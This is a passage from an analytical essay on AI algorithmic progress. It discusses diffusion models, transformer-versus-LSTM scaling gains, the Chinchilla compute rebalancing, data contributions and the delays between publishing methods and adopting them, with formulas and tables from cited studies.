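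Hardware explains only part of the delay before GPT-3. By OpenAI's estimates, AlphaGo Zero, the Go-playing system that DeepMind built in 2017, used about half as much compute as GPT-3. Someone could probably have trained a language model nearly as large as GPT-3 two years earlier, at higher cost, but few people had reason to think it would be worth the money. GPT-2 and the scaling laws that OpenAI published in early 2020 gave them some reason to think so. OpenAI also had to collect far more text and write software that could spread one model over thousands of GPUs.

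ChatGPT followed GPT-3 by two and a half years, and that gap had little to do with pretraining compute. GPT-3 still needed training to follow instructions. In early 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI described how they had done this using people's ratings of its answers. People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. For the full-sized model, the extra training took under 2% of the compute used for pretraining. Training on human preferences went back to 2017 work on simulated robots and video games, so ChatGPT combined two lines of invention and added a chat interface.

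### Learning to remove noise

The leading image generators of the late 2010s were generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A GAN trains two networks against each other. One makes images, and the other learns to tell them from real ones. GANs produced sharp pictures in a single pass, but their training was hard to keep stable, and they often failed to reproduce the full variety of their training images.

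Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues proposed diffusion models in 2015, using mathematics from the physics of systems that drift towards disorder. The method adds random noise to a training image in small steps until nothing of the image remains. A neural network learns to reverse each step. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes it step by step.

In the notation that later papers use, a noisy version of image x₀ at step t is

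x_t = √a_t · x₀ + √(1 − a_t) · ε

where ε is random noise and a_t falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. When a_t is 0.25, for example, the image keeps half its original strength and the noise has a strength of about 0.87. Thanks to this shortcut, training can jump straight to any step without simulating the ones before it.

The 2015 model learned by maximising a bound on the probability it gave to the training images. This bound has a separately weighted term for every step. The model produced recognisable digits and textures, and small, blurry photographs. It could not be compared with GANs at the time on the measure that later became standard, because Martin Heusel and colleagues only introduced that measure in 2017.

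The measure is the Fréchet inception distance, or FID. A network trained for image recognition converts real and generated images into lists of features. The mean μ and covariance Σ of those features then summarise each set, and the FID is the distance between the summaries:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

The subscripts r and g stand for real and generated, and Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and a score of zero means the two sets have the same statistics. Scores are comparable only within one dataset.

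### How diffusion caught up with GANs

In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon made the next advance from a different starting point. They trained a network to estimate the direction of change that would make a noisy image more probable. To generate an image, they took a hundred small steps at each of ten noise levels, from the noisiest to the cleanest. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, their method had an FID of 25.3, worse than the 21.7 that a good GAN had reached the year before.

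In June 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel showed that this method and the 2015 one were closely related, and they found a much simpler way to train. Their network sees a noisy image and the step number t, and guesses the noise. The loss is the squared error of the guess:

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖²

Here ε_θ is the network's output. This is essentially the 2015 objective without its weights on the different steps. Dropping them shifts training toward the noisier images, which are harder to denoise. The FID on CIFAR-10 fell to 3.17.

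Ho, Jain and Abbeel also trained the same network with the older, weighted objective, and it scored about 13, so the simpler objective cut the FID to a quarter. But 13 was already far better than the 25.3 reached in 2019, and much of that improvement presumably came from the network. The network was a U-Net, a 2015 design from medical imaging, with residual connections and group normalisation (2018). It also had layers of self-attention and received the step number in the transformer's code for word positions, so diffusion could not have developed quite this way without the work on translation.

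A lack of compute or data does not explain the five-year wait. The CIFAR-10 dataset dated from 2009. The model trained on it in 10.6 hours, using one Google device with eight processor cores and a combined peak speed of about 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Training therefore took at most 1.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about a ninth of what Google had used to train its translator in 2016.

A better explanation is that researchers put most of their effort into GANs, which were improving quickly, but this may not account for the whole delay. If group normalisation and self-attention were essential, nobody could have built the 2020 network before about 2018, so neglect would explain only two of the five years. It could explain more if older components would have worked nearly as well. The simplified objective needed no new hardware or data, so researchers could have tried it earlier.

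Diffusion models were still very slow to use. The 2020 model ran its network a thousand times to make one image. Later that year, Jiaming Song, Chenlin Meng and Stefano Ermon reported that making 50,000 tiny images took about 20 hours on one GPU, while a GAN needed less than a minute. They sampled from the same trained model without adding fresh noise at each step, which let them skip most of the steps. With their sampler, using 50 steps instead of a thousand cut the computation twentyfold and raised the FID, where lower is better, from 4.04 to 4.67.

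| Diffusion work | Test | Diffusion FID | GAN for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and Ermon, 2019 | CIFAR-10 | 25.3 | 21.7 |
| Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020 | CIFAR-10 | 3.17 | 3.26 (2.67 when given category labels) |
| Dhariwal and Nichol, 2021 | ImageNet, 256 × 256 pixels | 4.59 | 6.95 |
| Latent diffusion, 2021 | ImageNet, 256 × 256 pixels | 3.60 | 6.95 |

Diffusion models improved eightfold on CIFAR-10 in a year, but the record hardly moved. Over the same period, the FID score of GANs (lower is better) had fallen from 21.7 to about 3, so diffusion only drew roughly level with them. A method that starts behind its rivals doesn't advance the record while it is catching up, however fast it improves.

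Prafulla Dhariwal and Alex Nichol at OpenAI took the lead on larger images in May 2021. They enlarged and tuned the network, and added classifier guidance, in which a second network that recognises objects steers each denoising step towards a chosen category. On ImageNet, a set of over a million photographs in a thousand categories, their FID was 10.94 without guidance and 4.59 with it. BigGAN-deep, a strong GAN from 2018, had scored 6.95, so their model beat it only with guidance.

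The diffusion model set this quality record with more training compute than BigGAN-deep, about 960 V100 GPU-days compared with 128 to 256. Someone tracking the compute needed to match the GAN would have seen no sudden saving from diffusion in 2021.

### Smaller images and public generators

In December 2021 Robin Rombach and colleagues made diffusion require much less computation by running it on compressed images. They first trained one network to compress an image into a small grid of numbers and another to restore it. The diffusion model then works only on the grid, the "latent" space that gives latent diffusion its name. A 256 × 256 colour image consists of 196,608 numbers, and the compressed version that worked best on ImageNet had 12,288, a sixteenth as many. The restoring network fills in fine texture, which takes up most of the pixels but matters little to what the picture shows.

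With a newer form of guidance, latent diffusion scored 3.60 on ImageNet after about 270 V100-days of training. This beat Dhariwal and Nichol's result with less than a third of the compute. It still took at least as much compute as BigGAN-deep, and GANs were also still improving. A much larger GAN, StyleGAN-XL, reached 2.30 on the same test in early 2022.

2022 became the year of public image generators because they could draw from a written description, which required more than diffusion. In January 2021, OpenAI had released CLIP, a pair of networks trained on 400 million captioned images to score how well a caption fits a picture. The non-profit LAION then published links to billions of captioned images from the web. OpenAI's DALL·E 2 appeared in April 2022, Midjourney opened to the public in July, and Stable Diffusion followed in August. Stable Diffusion combined latent diffusion with CLIP's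 text network and LAION's data. Its developers reported using 150,000 GPU-hours, more than twenty times as many as the ImageNet model, and Stable Diffusion's chips were faster.

Getting from the latent diffusion paper to Stable Diffusion took eight months and mostly required more data and compute, whereas progress in the six years before the paper had mostly required new ideas.

### One invention or several

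With unlimited compute and engineering help but no further ideas, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio could have built a larger recurrent translator, but it would still have had a fixed vocabulary, and deep networks would still have been difficult to train. Sohl-Dickstein's team could have trained a bigger diffusion model, but with an objective that later scored four times worse than its replacement. Neither system would have come close to those of 2020 and 2022. The transformer needed fewer new ideas to lead to GPT-3, which is recognisably its decoder at enormous size. Pretraining it on general text was a further idea, but other researchers had already tried that with recurrent networks.

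On this test, the history from attention to the transformer and most of the history of diffusion models were sequences of inventions. The period from the transformer to GPT-3 was much closer to one invention with a long delay.

Residual connections and simpler objectives could instead be seen as the development any new idea needs, and counted as part of the original invention's delay. The measured trend looks the same either way, but the two descriptions differ in what would have shortened the wait. Money and GPUs can end a delay in scaling up, but they do not directly supply an idea that nobody has had. Hindsight also distorts lists of delays, because people treat the 2014 and 2015 papers as starting points based on what others later added to them, and leave out similar papers that led nowhere.

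If a method's total gain comes from several separate inventions, each one is a smaller jump. At threefold progress a year, a sevenfold saving equals almost two years of progress. If four techniques contribute equally to that saving, each provides a saving of about 1.6-fold, or about five months of progress. Jumps of that size need much less smoothing to blend into a trend. This favours the rival explanation, that the trend is the sum of many small improvements.

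A breakthrough with several components can still arrive all at once. Vaswani and colleagues combined ideas from 2015, 2016 and 2017 in one model and released the code, so the effects of those ideas reached the frontier on the same day. Chen and colleagues later showed that researchers could have improved recurrent translators by adding most of the ideas one at a time. Combining them produced a jump that might not have occurred if researchers had adopted each idea as it appeared.

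The strongest example of delay smoothing out a breakthrough is therefore the three years between the transformer and GPT-3, when compute per model grew about 14,000-fold. But a larger training run counts as more compute, not better efficiency, so the delay could have spread out the efficiency gain only if the transformer's compute savings grew with scale. Otherwise, the full gain had already reached the efficiency frontier in 2017.

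## Gains that grow with the size of the training run

The transformer's efficiency gains probably grew with scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs at a range of small sizes and found that the transformer's advantage widened as the runs grew. If the pattern holds at the sizes developers use, a single change of method in 2017 could have produced years of apparent progress without further inventions.

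### How one switch keeps paying

Reducible loss is the part of the loss that a better model could still remove. In a series of well-balanced training runs, it falls roughly as a power of compute. Suppose it equals P·C^(−a) under the old method and Q·C^(−b) under the new one, with b larger than a, so that the new method makes better use of extra compute. An old-method run with compute C and a new-method run with compute C′ reach the same loss when

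P·C^(−a) = Q·C′^(−b)

Solving for C′ and dividing C by it gives the compute-equivalent gain:

f(C) = C/C′ = (P/Q)^(1/b) · C^(1 − a/b)

If a and b are equal, the exponent is zero and the method saves the same proportion of compute at every size, but if b is larger, the gain grows with size. Gundlach and colleagues measured a = 0.067 for LSTMs and b = 0.093 for transformers. The exponent is therefore about 0.28, so the gain nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute.

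But developers spend their growing budgets on the new method, so C′ is what rises each year. The gain is proportional to C′^(b/a − 1), or about C′^0.39. Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate that the training compute of notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year. To keep pace with transformers whose compute grows at that rate, LSTMs would need their compute to grow about 7.1-fold a year. The transformer's gain over the LSTM therefore rises by a factor of 7.1/4.1, or about 73% a year.

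Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines developers who switch from LSTMs to transformers in 2018 and then change only the size of their models until 2025. Their gain over LSTMs grows throughout that period, even though their algorithms stay the same.

This kind of progress is visible only when the performance target changes. For any fixed loss, the transformer saves a fixed amount of compute, so a chart of the least compute needed to reach that loss would show one sudden drop. The gain grows because larger transformers reach losses that nobody reached with an LSTM, so they are increasingly compared with hypothetical LSTM training runs.

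### Small changes, and one large one

Gundlach and colleagues started with ablations, experiments that swap one component of a model for an older version and measure how much extra compute the model then needs. They used a transformer with 3.6 million parameters and a target loss of 5.3.

| Change | Purpose of the component | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising before each layer instead of after it | Keeps the values inside the network in a stable range | 1.87 |
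| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent | Turns errors into parameter changes | 1.67 |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal position codes | Represents word order | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU | Transforms the values within a layer | 1.17 |
| Newer learning-rate schedules | Set the size of the changes during training | Under 1.05 |

These gains overlap. Gundlach and colleagues built a "retro" transformer by undoing four of the changes made since 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. They compare this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car, where it might run worse than in a Model T. An old component can be similarly mismatched with a new model, so an ablation exaggerates the gain from replacing it.

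The full move from an LSTM to a modern transformer produced a measured 7.9-fold gain, compared with the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying the gains of the separate changes. Published estimates for other improvements, including better data, bring the small-scale total to about 76-fold. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023, nearly 300 times as much.

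Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text, tuning the learning rate for each design. The transformer's gain in compute efficiency over the LSTM was 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3 and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4. The retro and modern transformers had nearly the same scaling exponent (0.089 and 0.093), so later changes to the transformer seem to save about the same proportion of compute at any size.

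They then extended the fitted lines to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their figure for a notable model in 2023. At that size, the switch from LSTMs to transformers gives a 352-fold efficiency gain. Correcting how developers divided compute between parameters and data multiplies that by 3.7, and the changes that save the same proportion at every scale multiply it by another 2.6, for a total of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, the first two changes, whose gains depend on scale, make up 88% of the total.

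The same extrapolation puts the transformer's gain at about 77-fold at 2017's level of compute. By 2023, the two scale-dependent changes together give a gain of about 1,300-fold. On a logarithmic scale, 60% of that was available at the switch to the transformer, and the other 40% came from larger runs and the later correction. A 77-fold gain equals about four years of progress at threefold a year, so the transformer's arrival would still have been noticeable, even though its effect continued to grow with scale.

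The initial jump was probably much smaller for developers who already had good recurrent networks. Gundlach and colleagues used a plain, one-layer LSTM that someone could have built in 2012 as their baseline. Chen and colleagues' recurrent translator, which included additions introduced between 2012 and 2017, needed hardly any more FLOP than a transformer. Some of the 77-fold gain therefore comes from earlier inventions.

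### The same models, with and without progress

The choice of reference method can completely change the measured rate of progress. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its many sub-networks, so it uses less compute than a "dense" model, which uses all its parameters for every token. Gundlach and colleagues assume this saving is a constant factor of two. They consider a series of mixture-of-experts transformers, each trained with more compute than the last. The efficiency gain over LSTMs grows by about 63% a year, but the gain over dense transformers stays at a factor of two, so its growth rate is zero.

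The 63% figure is a little below the 73% calculated above. The result depends on which transformer exponent one uses, and the retro transformer's 0.089 would give 59%.

A developer can reduce how much compute growth inflates measured efficiency gains by comparing each new model with the previous year's method. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an example with invented numbers. A company trains a model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. The 2025 method would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the second model, so the apparent gain is 3.3-fold. If the company instead uses the 2026 method at the 2025 budget, the old method would need 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the resulting model, a 2.5-fold gain. Compute growth still inflates the year-on-year result, but by far less than in a comparison with a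 method from 2012. Davidson guesses that AI companies measure progress roughly this way.

### A mistake that grew with scale

The second scale-dependent change was a new way to divide compute between model size and training text, and it needed no new kind of network. With a fixed amount of compute, developers can train a large model on little text or a smaller model on more. In the scaling laws that OpenAI published in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any increase in compute to make the model larger. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times as many parameters but only 1.9 times as much text. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow about equally, and they trained a model called Chinchilla that way.

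Later researchers traced the error to Kaplan and colleagues' small test runs and to details of how they counted parameters and set the learning rate. Gundlach and colleagues work out its cost by assuming that Hoffmann and colleagues' formula is correct. They put the parameters and tokens that the Kaplan rule prescribes into the formula, read off the loss, and ask how little compute a balanced run would need to reach it. Their equation gives these savings:

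| Compute of the run following the Kaplan rule (FLOP) | Gain from rebalancing |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.2 |
| 10²¹ | 1.8 |
| 10²² | 3.4 |
| 10²³ | 7.3 |
| 10²⁴ | 18 |

The mistake made almost no difference at small sizes, which helps explain why it lasted two years. Byrnes says that finding it required many expensive training runs, and suggests that researchers caught it fairly soon after it began to matter.

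Developers may not have followed the rule closely. For GPT-3's compute budget, the rule gives about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, and by the equation such a run would use 11 times as much compute as necessary. OpenAI used about a third as many parameters and three times as many tokens. By Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, that run used only about three times as much compute as a balanced run would have needed to match it. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know which recipe many developers used.

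Whatever its size, this gain probably came as a jump. If developers had balanced their runs correctly from the start, the benefit would have grown from zero as their budgets rose. Instead, they discovered the mistake when it was already wasting a lot of compute, so the next properly balanced run recovered the whole loss at once. A gain that grows with scale arrives gradually only if developers adopt the method while the gain is still small.

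### Other methods that need large models

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, propose that the most valuable inventions tend to be those whose benefits grow with scale, which they call compute-dependent. From published results, they estimate gains of 20 to 50 times for the transformer, 7 to 11 times for mixture of experts and about 5 to 7 times for sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones. They estimate gains of about 1.7 times each for layer normalisation and rotary position encodings, which help at any size. In Josephson (2025), *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, one of the co-authors suggests that compute-dependent methods account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain.

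The transformer estimate is too high for a comparison between single models. Both ends of the range come from Vaswani and colleagues' translation results, which compare one transformer with an ensemble of convolutional networks. Compared with the best single competing model, the savings were about sixfold and fivefold.

Sanderson and colleagues also tested some methods on small versions of GPT-2, training each for 50,000 steps. A gain below 1 means a method wasted compute.

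| Method | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position codes | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalisation, rotary codes and FlashAttention together | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sparse attention and multi-query attention did better in the larger model, as the theory predicts, but neither improved on the baseline. The supposedly compute-independent methods lost about half of their combined gain when the model doubled in size, so their value also depends on scale, but in the opposite direction. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and Sanderson and colleagues did not test mixture of experts. Some of the numbers also conflict, because both attention variants had a lower loss than the baseline in the larger model, which should have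 given them gains above 1.

Multi-query attention lets the parallel attention calculations share their keys and values, so the model has less to keep in memory. When Noam Shazeer introduced it in 2019, it barely changed training speed, but it made the decoder about twelve times as fast at generating text. Josephson explains that memory was not a major problem for the small models of the time, and that the method became important once models grew. Its delayed benefit was a lower cost of running models, which a measure of training compute leaves out.

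### How far the extrapolation can be trusted

The largest transformer in Gundlach and colleagues' scaling experiments used roughly 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, by the 6 × N × D rule. Extending the transformer line to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP means extrapolating to about 65,000 times that compute. The LSTM line has to be extended further, because an LSTM would need about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match the 2023 transformer, more than a hundred million times the compute of the largest LSTM run. Even the 29-fold gain at a loss of 4.4 seems to depend on extending the LSTM line slightly beyond the data.

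Small errors in the exponents grow when the curves are extrapolated this far. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction while holding the loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP to its measured value. The total gain for 2023 then ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the exponent without holding the measured loss fixed, the range was 17 to 2.16 million, though most of that spread comes from curves that no longer fit the experiments. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every case, so the ranking of the changes is more reliable than the estimate of the total gain.

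The fitted lines match the data closely, but the LSTMs may not have been as good as they could be. Researchers have spent years learning to scale transformers, and Gundlach and colleagues found very little comparable work on LSTMs. They took most of their LSTM settings from a 2017 study, so training corrected the LSTM over stretches of only 32 tokens, while the transformer saw 128. They tuned the learning rate at each size and found that a second layer made the LSTM worse, but they accept that a wider search of settings might narrow the gap or even change the exponent.

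Earlier studies disagree about whether exponents depend on the design of the network. Droppo and Elibol (2021) also found that transformers improved faster with scale than LSTMs, though in models of speech. Hestness and colleagues (2017) found little change in exponents between designs, as did Bansal and colleagues (2022) in machine translation. Data also affects the exponents. Gundlach and colleagues' exponent of 0.093 agrees with one careful replication, but Hoffmann and colleagues got 0.154 with different text and a different tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens.

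Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000 is about 6.5 times the 3,360, a gap equivalent to about 19% a year over eleven years. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that the gap could come from better data, better tokenizers, many small inventions or errors in their exponents. It may also not be real, since Whitfill (2025) argues that a bias could have inflated the older estimate about tenfold.

The evidence for a growing gap between LSTMs and transformers is reasonably good at small scale. At large scale, the size of the gap is uncertain by at least a factor of ten in either direction, and researchers are unlikely to train an LSTM with 10²⁵ FLOP to measure it.

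### How much of the progress was data

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* calls "algorithmic progress" a bit of a misnomer, because measured progress includes better training text. Millidge (2025) had argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* that data accounted for the larger part of this progress, and the small-scale experiments by Patel and Han supported this.

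Patel and Han's 12-fold gain from data and 3.7-fold gain from design equal 51% and 24% a year. Multiplying the two would give a 44-fold gain, but going from the oldest design and dataset to the newest improved efficiency only about 15-fold, or 57% a year. Measured in compute, the gains therefore overlapped considerably, much as the components in Gundlach and colleagues' ablations did. Patel and Han describe the two sources as mostly independent because adding a design effect to a data effect explained most of the variation in test scores.

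Patel and Han tested only transformers, starting with GPT-2, so their result excludes any gain from the switch from LSTMs. Their runs were also too small to show gains that appear only in large models. The best dataset can also depend on the size of the run. The Pile, a large and varied collection, did worse in their tests than the 9 billion tokens of OpenWebText, but they expect it to do better than OpenWebText in larger runs, where a small dataset runs out.

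Byrnes divides progress since 2018 into five parts, stressing that these are rough, non-expert estimates. The first is improvements to the core learning method, which probably amount to a gain of less than tenfold, or about 30% a year, excluding the transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction. The second is changes that made long inputs practical, whose effect Byrnes does not estimate. The third is adjustments to particular hardware, which take constant work but have a limit because no chip can be more than 100% busy. The fourth is data, including text generated by larger models to train smaller ones. The fifth is changes such as training on human preferences and step-by-step reasoning, which make models more useful in ways other than saving compute.

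As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small model by Andrej Karpathy that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks. Training it cost about $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Cheaper hardware could account for a factor of 6 in that 600-fold saving, better learning methods for 5, hardware-specific adjustments for 2.5 and data for 8. These factors are guesses chosen to fit the total, so they show only that the account is possible.

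In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach estimated a faster rate of progress, about 1.6-fold a year with the data and model size held fixed. The estimate is based on results from a public contest to train a small GPT-2-like model as quickly as possible.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han, design only | Transformers up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.24 |
| Byrnes, core learning method | Since 2018, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla | About 1.3 |
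| Patel and Han, design and data | Transformers up to 10¹⁹ FLOP | 1.57 |
| Gundlach, fixed data and size | Small models in a speed contest | About 1.6 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Measured against LSTMs as compute grows | About 2.1 |
| Ho and colleagues | Published models of all sizes | About 2.8 |

The estimates made with small or fixed compute are all well below the two made by following models as they grow. Gains that depend on scale would produce this pattern, though differences in tests and periods could also explain part of it. The lower rates still reflect real progress that larger training runs cannot explain.

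### What compute growth still explains

In December 2026 Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train (Radar Digital, *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, 2026). Anthropic's Sam McCandlish added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

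The 10²⁶ limit includes post-training, as a forum user notes in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the limit.

These runs are smaller than the earlier trend would predict. If training compute had grown 4.1-fold a year from GPT-3's 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, it would have reached about 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by 2026. A 2026 model trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP implies growth of at most 2.6-fold a year. At that rate, the transformer's gain over the LSTM would still rise by up to 45% a year, but GPT-3 was already a transformer, so this rise can't explain why a 2026 model is better than GPT-3.

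Kaplan's conclusion conflicts less with Patel and Han's than it appears to, because the two cover different kinds of training. Patel and Han studied pretraining, and they acknowledge that many recent gains came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is trained to repeat what succeeds. Kaplan's data show how much this can add. Radar Digital reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149, while GPT-4.5 scored 137 despite a better pretraining loss. The tests were not run under identical conditions, but the differences are in capabilities that pretraining loss cannot measure.

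Growing compute is therefore a plausible cause of much of the smooth progress between 2017 and 2023, because developers had adopted one method whose advantage increased with scale and they enlarged their training runs at a fairly regular rate. It explains the years since less well. If scale-dependent gains from older inventions were still the main source of algorithmic progress, slower growth in training runs should have slowed that progress, but Kaplan describes the opposite. Most of the recent gains must then come from new methods, better data and reinforcement learning, which makes the rival explanation that many separate improvements add up to a smooth trend more plausible.

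Compute can limit progress even when the final training runs are modest. Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers also need it to test which new methods work.

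## Testing, software and hardware as sources of delay

A developer that wants to use a newly published method first rebuilds it in its own code and tests it on a small model, then on larger ones. Its engineers write code that runs the method quickly on the developer's chips and works when thousands of chips share one model. They also need software to run the finished model for users. The method then has to wait for the next large training run, because changing a model's basic design partway through a run usually means starting again.

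### Most published improvements do not carry over

Testing new methods takes time partly because most of them fail. Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, rebuilt more than 40 published transformer modifications in a single codebase. Their standard model had 223 million parameters. They trained each version on about 34 billion tokens with the same settings, then tested it on language understanding, summarising and question answering, and separately on translation. Most modifications brought no meaningful improvement.

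| Version | Final loss | Training steps per second |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer | 1.838 | 3.50 |
| RMSNorm (a simpler way of keeping values in range) | 1.821 | 3.68 |
| SwiGLU (lets one part of a layer control how much of another part passes through) | 1.789 | 3.53 |
| Mixture of experts | 1.785 | 3.20 |
| Evolved Transformer (a design found by automated search) | 1.863 | 3.09 |
| Dynamic convolution (replaces attention with a filter over nearby words) | 2.047 | 2.65 |

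Most of the modifications that helped were minor, added parameters, slowed training, or had been developed in the same codebase. To check for mistakes, Narang and colleagues contacted the inventors of 12 methods, and all six who replied confirmed that the reimplementations were correct. The team also tried to improve its results with the Universal Transformer, which applies the same layer repeatedly. Only two of 25 new configurations improved on the first attempt, and the best reached a loss of 2.265, still worse than the standard transformer's 2.182 at the same point in training.

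RMSNorm, SwiGLU and mixture of experts did well in this test and later became common. The results appeared in February 2021, but most developers adopted RMSNorm and SwiGLU about two years later, so a lack of evidence explains only part of the delay.

In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with 19 other modifications on models of 1.2 billion parameters. They trained the standard model three times with different random starting points to see how much its scores varied by chance. With 19 comparisons at the usual 5% threshold, there is a 62% chance that at least one useless method looks significant, so they also applied a stricter threshold, which only two modifications passed.

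One of the two, HybridNorm, then failed at 3 billion parameters, where training broke down in all three attempts between steps 2,800 and 3,500. The combination that scored best at 3 billion parameters had ranked only seventh at 1.2 billion. Similar loss also did not guarantee similar accuracy. A model using attention without softmax had a loss only 2.4% above the standard model's, but its accuracy on 12 benchmarks was 16 percentage points lower.

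Small tests can also reject methods that would have worked. Zhao and colleagues used one training recipe for every method, and they acknowledge that some of the methods that failed might be stable with different settings or useful in much larger models. A developer who wants to avoid both kinds of mistake has to test at several sizes, and the largest test costs far more than the smallest.

### Why waiting can pay

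Suppose that a method which fails in a large run costs the developer half of its compute before it returns to the old design. If the method has a compute-equivalent gain of G, using it without further testing pays on average (measuring gains and losses on a logarithmic scale) only when the chance of failure is below

ln G / (ln G + ln 2)

The limit is 21% for a 1.2-fold gain and 74% for a sevenfold gain. So it makes sense to wait for more evidence about small improvements, which hardly need smoothing anyway. But a developer who expects a sevenfold gain has good reason to gamble, or at least to pay for a large test immediately. A developer who waits can also learn from other people's tests for free.

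Meta was cautious in designing Llama 3 in 2024. Its largest version was a dense model with 405 billion parameters, although other companies had already released mixture-of-experts models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) mentions trade-offs in efficiency and in stability at scale, and points out that Llama 3 outperformed those models. Meta switched to mixture of experts nine months later, with Llama 4 in April 2025. If a dense model could already outperform its competitors, the possible saving from switching had to justify the risk to a very expensive training run.

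Experiments also require more compute than they used to. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute used for the experiments in each original paper. Nine needed a negligible amount. Among the rest, compute rose about 2.5-fold a year (95% confidence interval 1.9 to 3.4). The experiments in the transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, while those in a 2024 paper on training models to predict several tokens at once took 3.85 × 10²³, more than it took to train GPT-3.

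This growth is slower than the 4.1-fold yearly growth that Gundlach and colleagues used for notable training runs, so the typical experiment has shrunk relative to the largest models. Barnett's figures leave out failed attempts and most later tests at scale. But half of the innovations would have been possible with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2. A lack of compute for the first experiments is therefore a poor explanation for most delays, although limited compute may well explain some of the wait for convincing large tests.

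Some methods need many chips for a short time instead of a lot of total compute. To test a way of dividing a model among thousands of GPUs, researchers need all of those GPUs but only have to run a few training steps. One such method in Barnett's catalogue used more than 5,000 times the hardware capacity used for the original transformer, but a negligible amount of total compute.

The wait for the next large run is easier to estimate. If a developer starts one every year and methods become ready at random times, the wait averages six months and can be anything from zero to twelve. With many developers on different schedules, this step alone would produce an adoption curve with a rise time of about ten months. For a single developer, it makes progress more abrupt, because all the methods that became ready during the year enter the same model.

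### From publication to Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3

Barnett also gives a publication date for each innovation. The median lag from publication is 28 months, counting to July 2024 for innovations in Llama 3 and to December 2024 for those only in DeepSeek-V3. The middle half of the lags run from about 11 to 57 months, and the full range is 0 to 131. The two lags of zero are for methods that the developers introduced in the models' own reports. The longest is for a GPU programming technique from 2014 that DeepSeek used ten years later.

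These figures are upper limits, since earlier models in each family had already used some of the methods. RMSNorm took 57 months to reach Llama 3, for example, but only 40 to reach the first LLaMA. The catalogue also includes only methods that succeeded, and anything published in 2024 could only have a short lag. DeepSeek was founded in 2023 and had no older inventions to use, so its use of five of its own inventions within a year of publishing them is weak evidence that developers trust their own tests more than other people's.

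This wide range mostly reflects differences between methods rather than between developers adopting the same method, so it would not by itself make progress gradual.

### Mixture of experts, from 1991 to 2025

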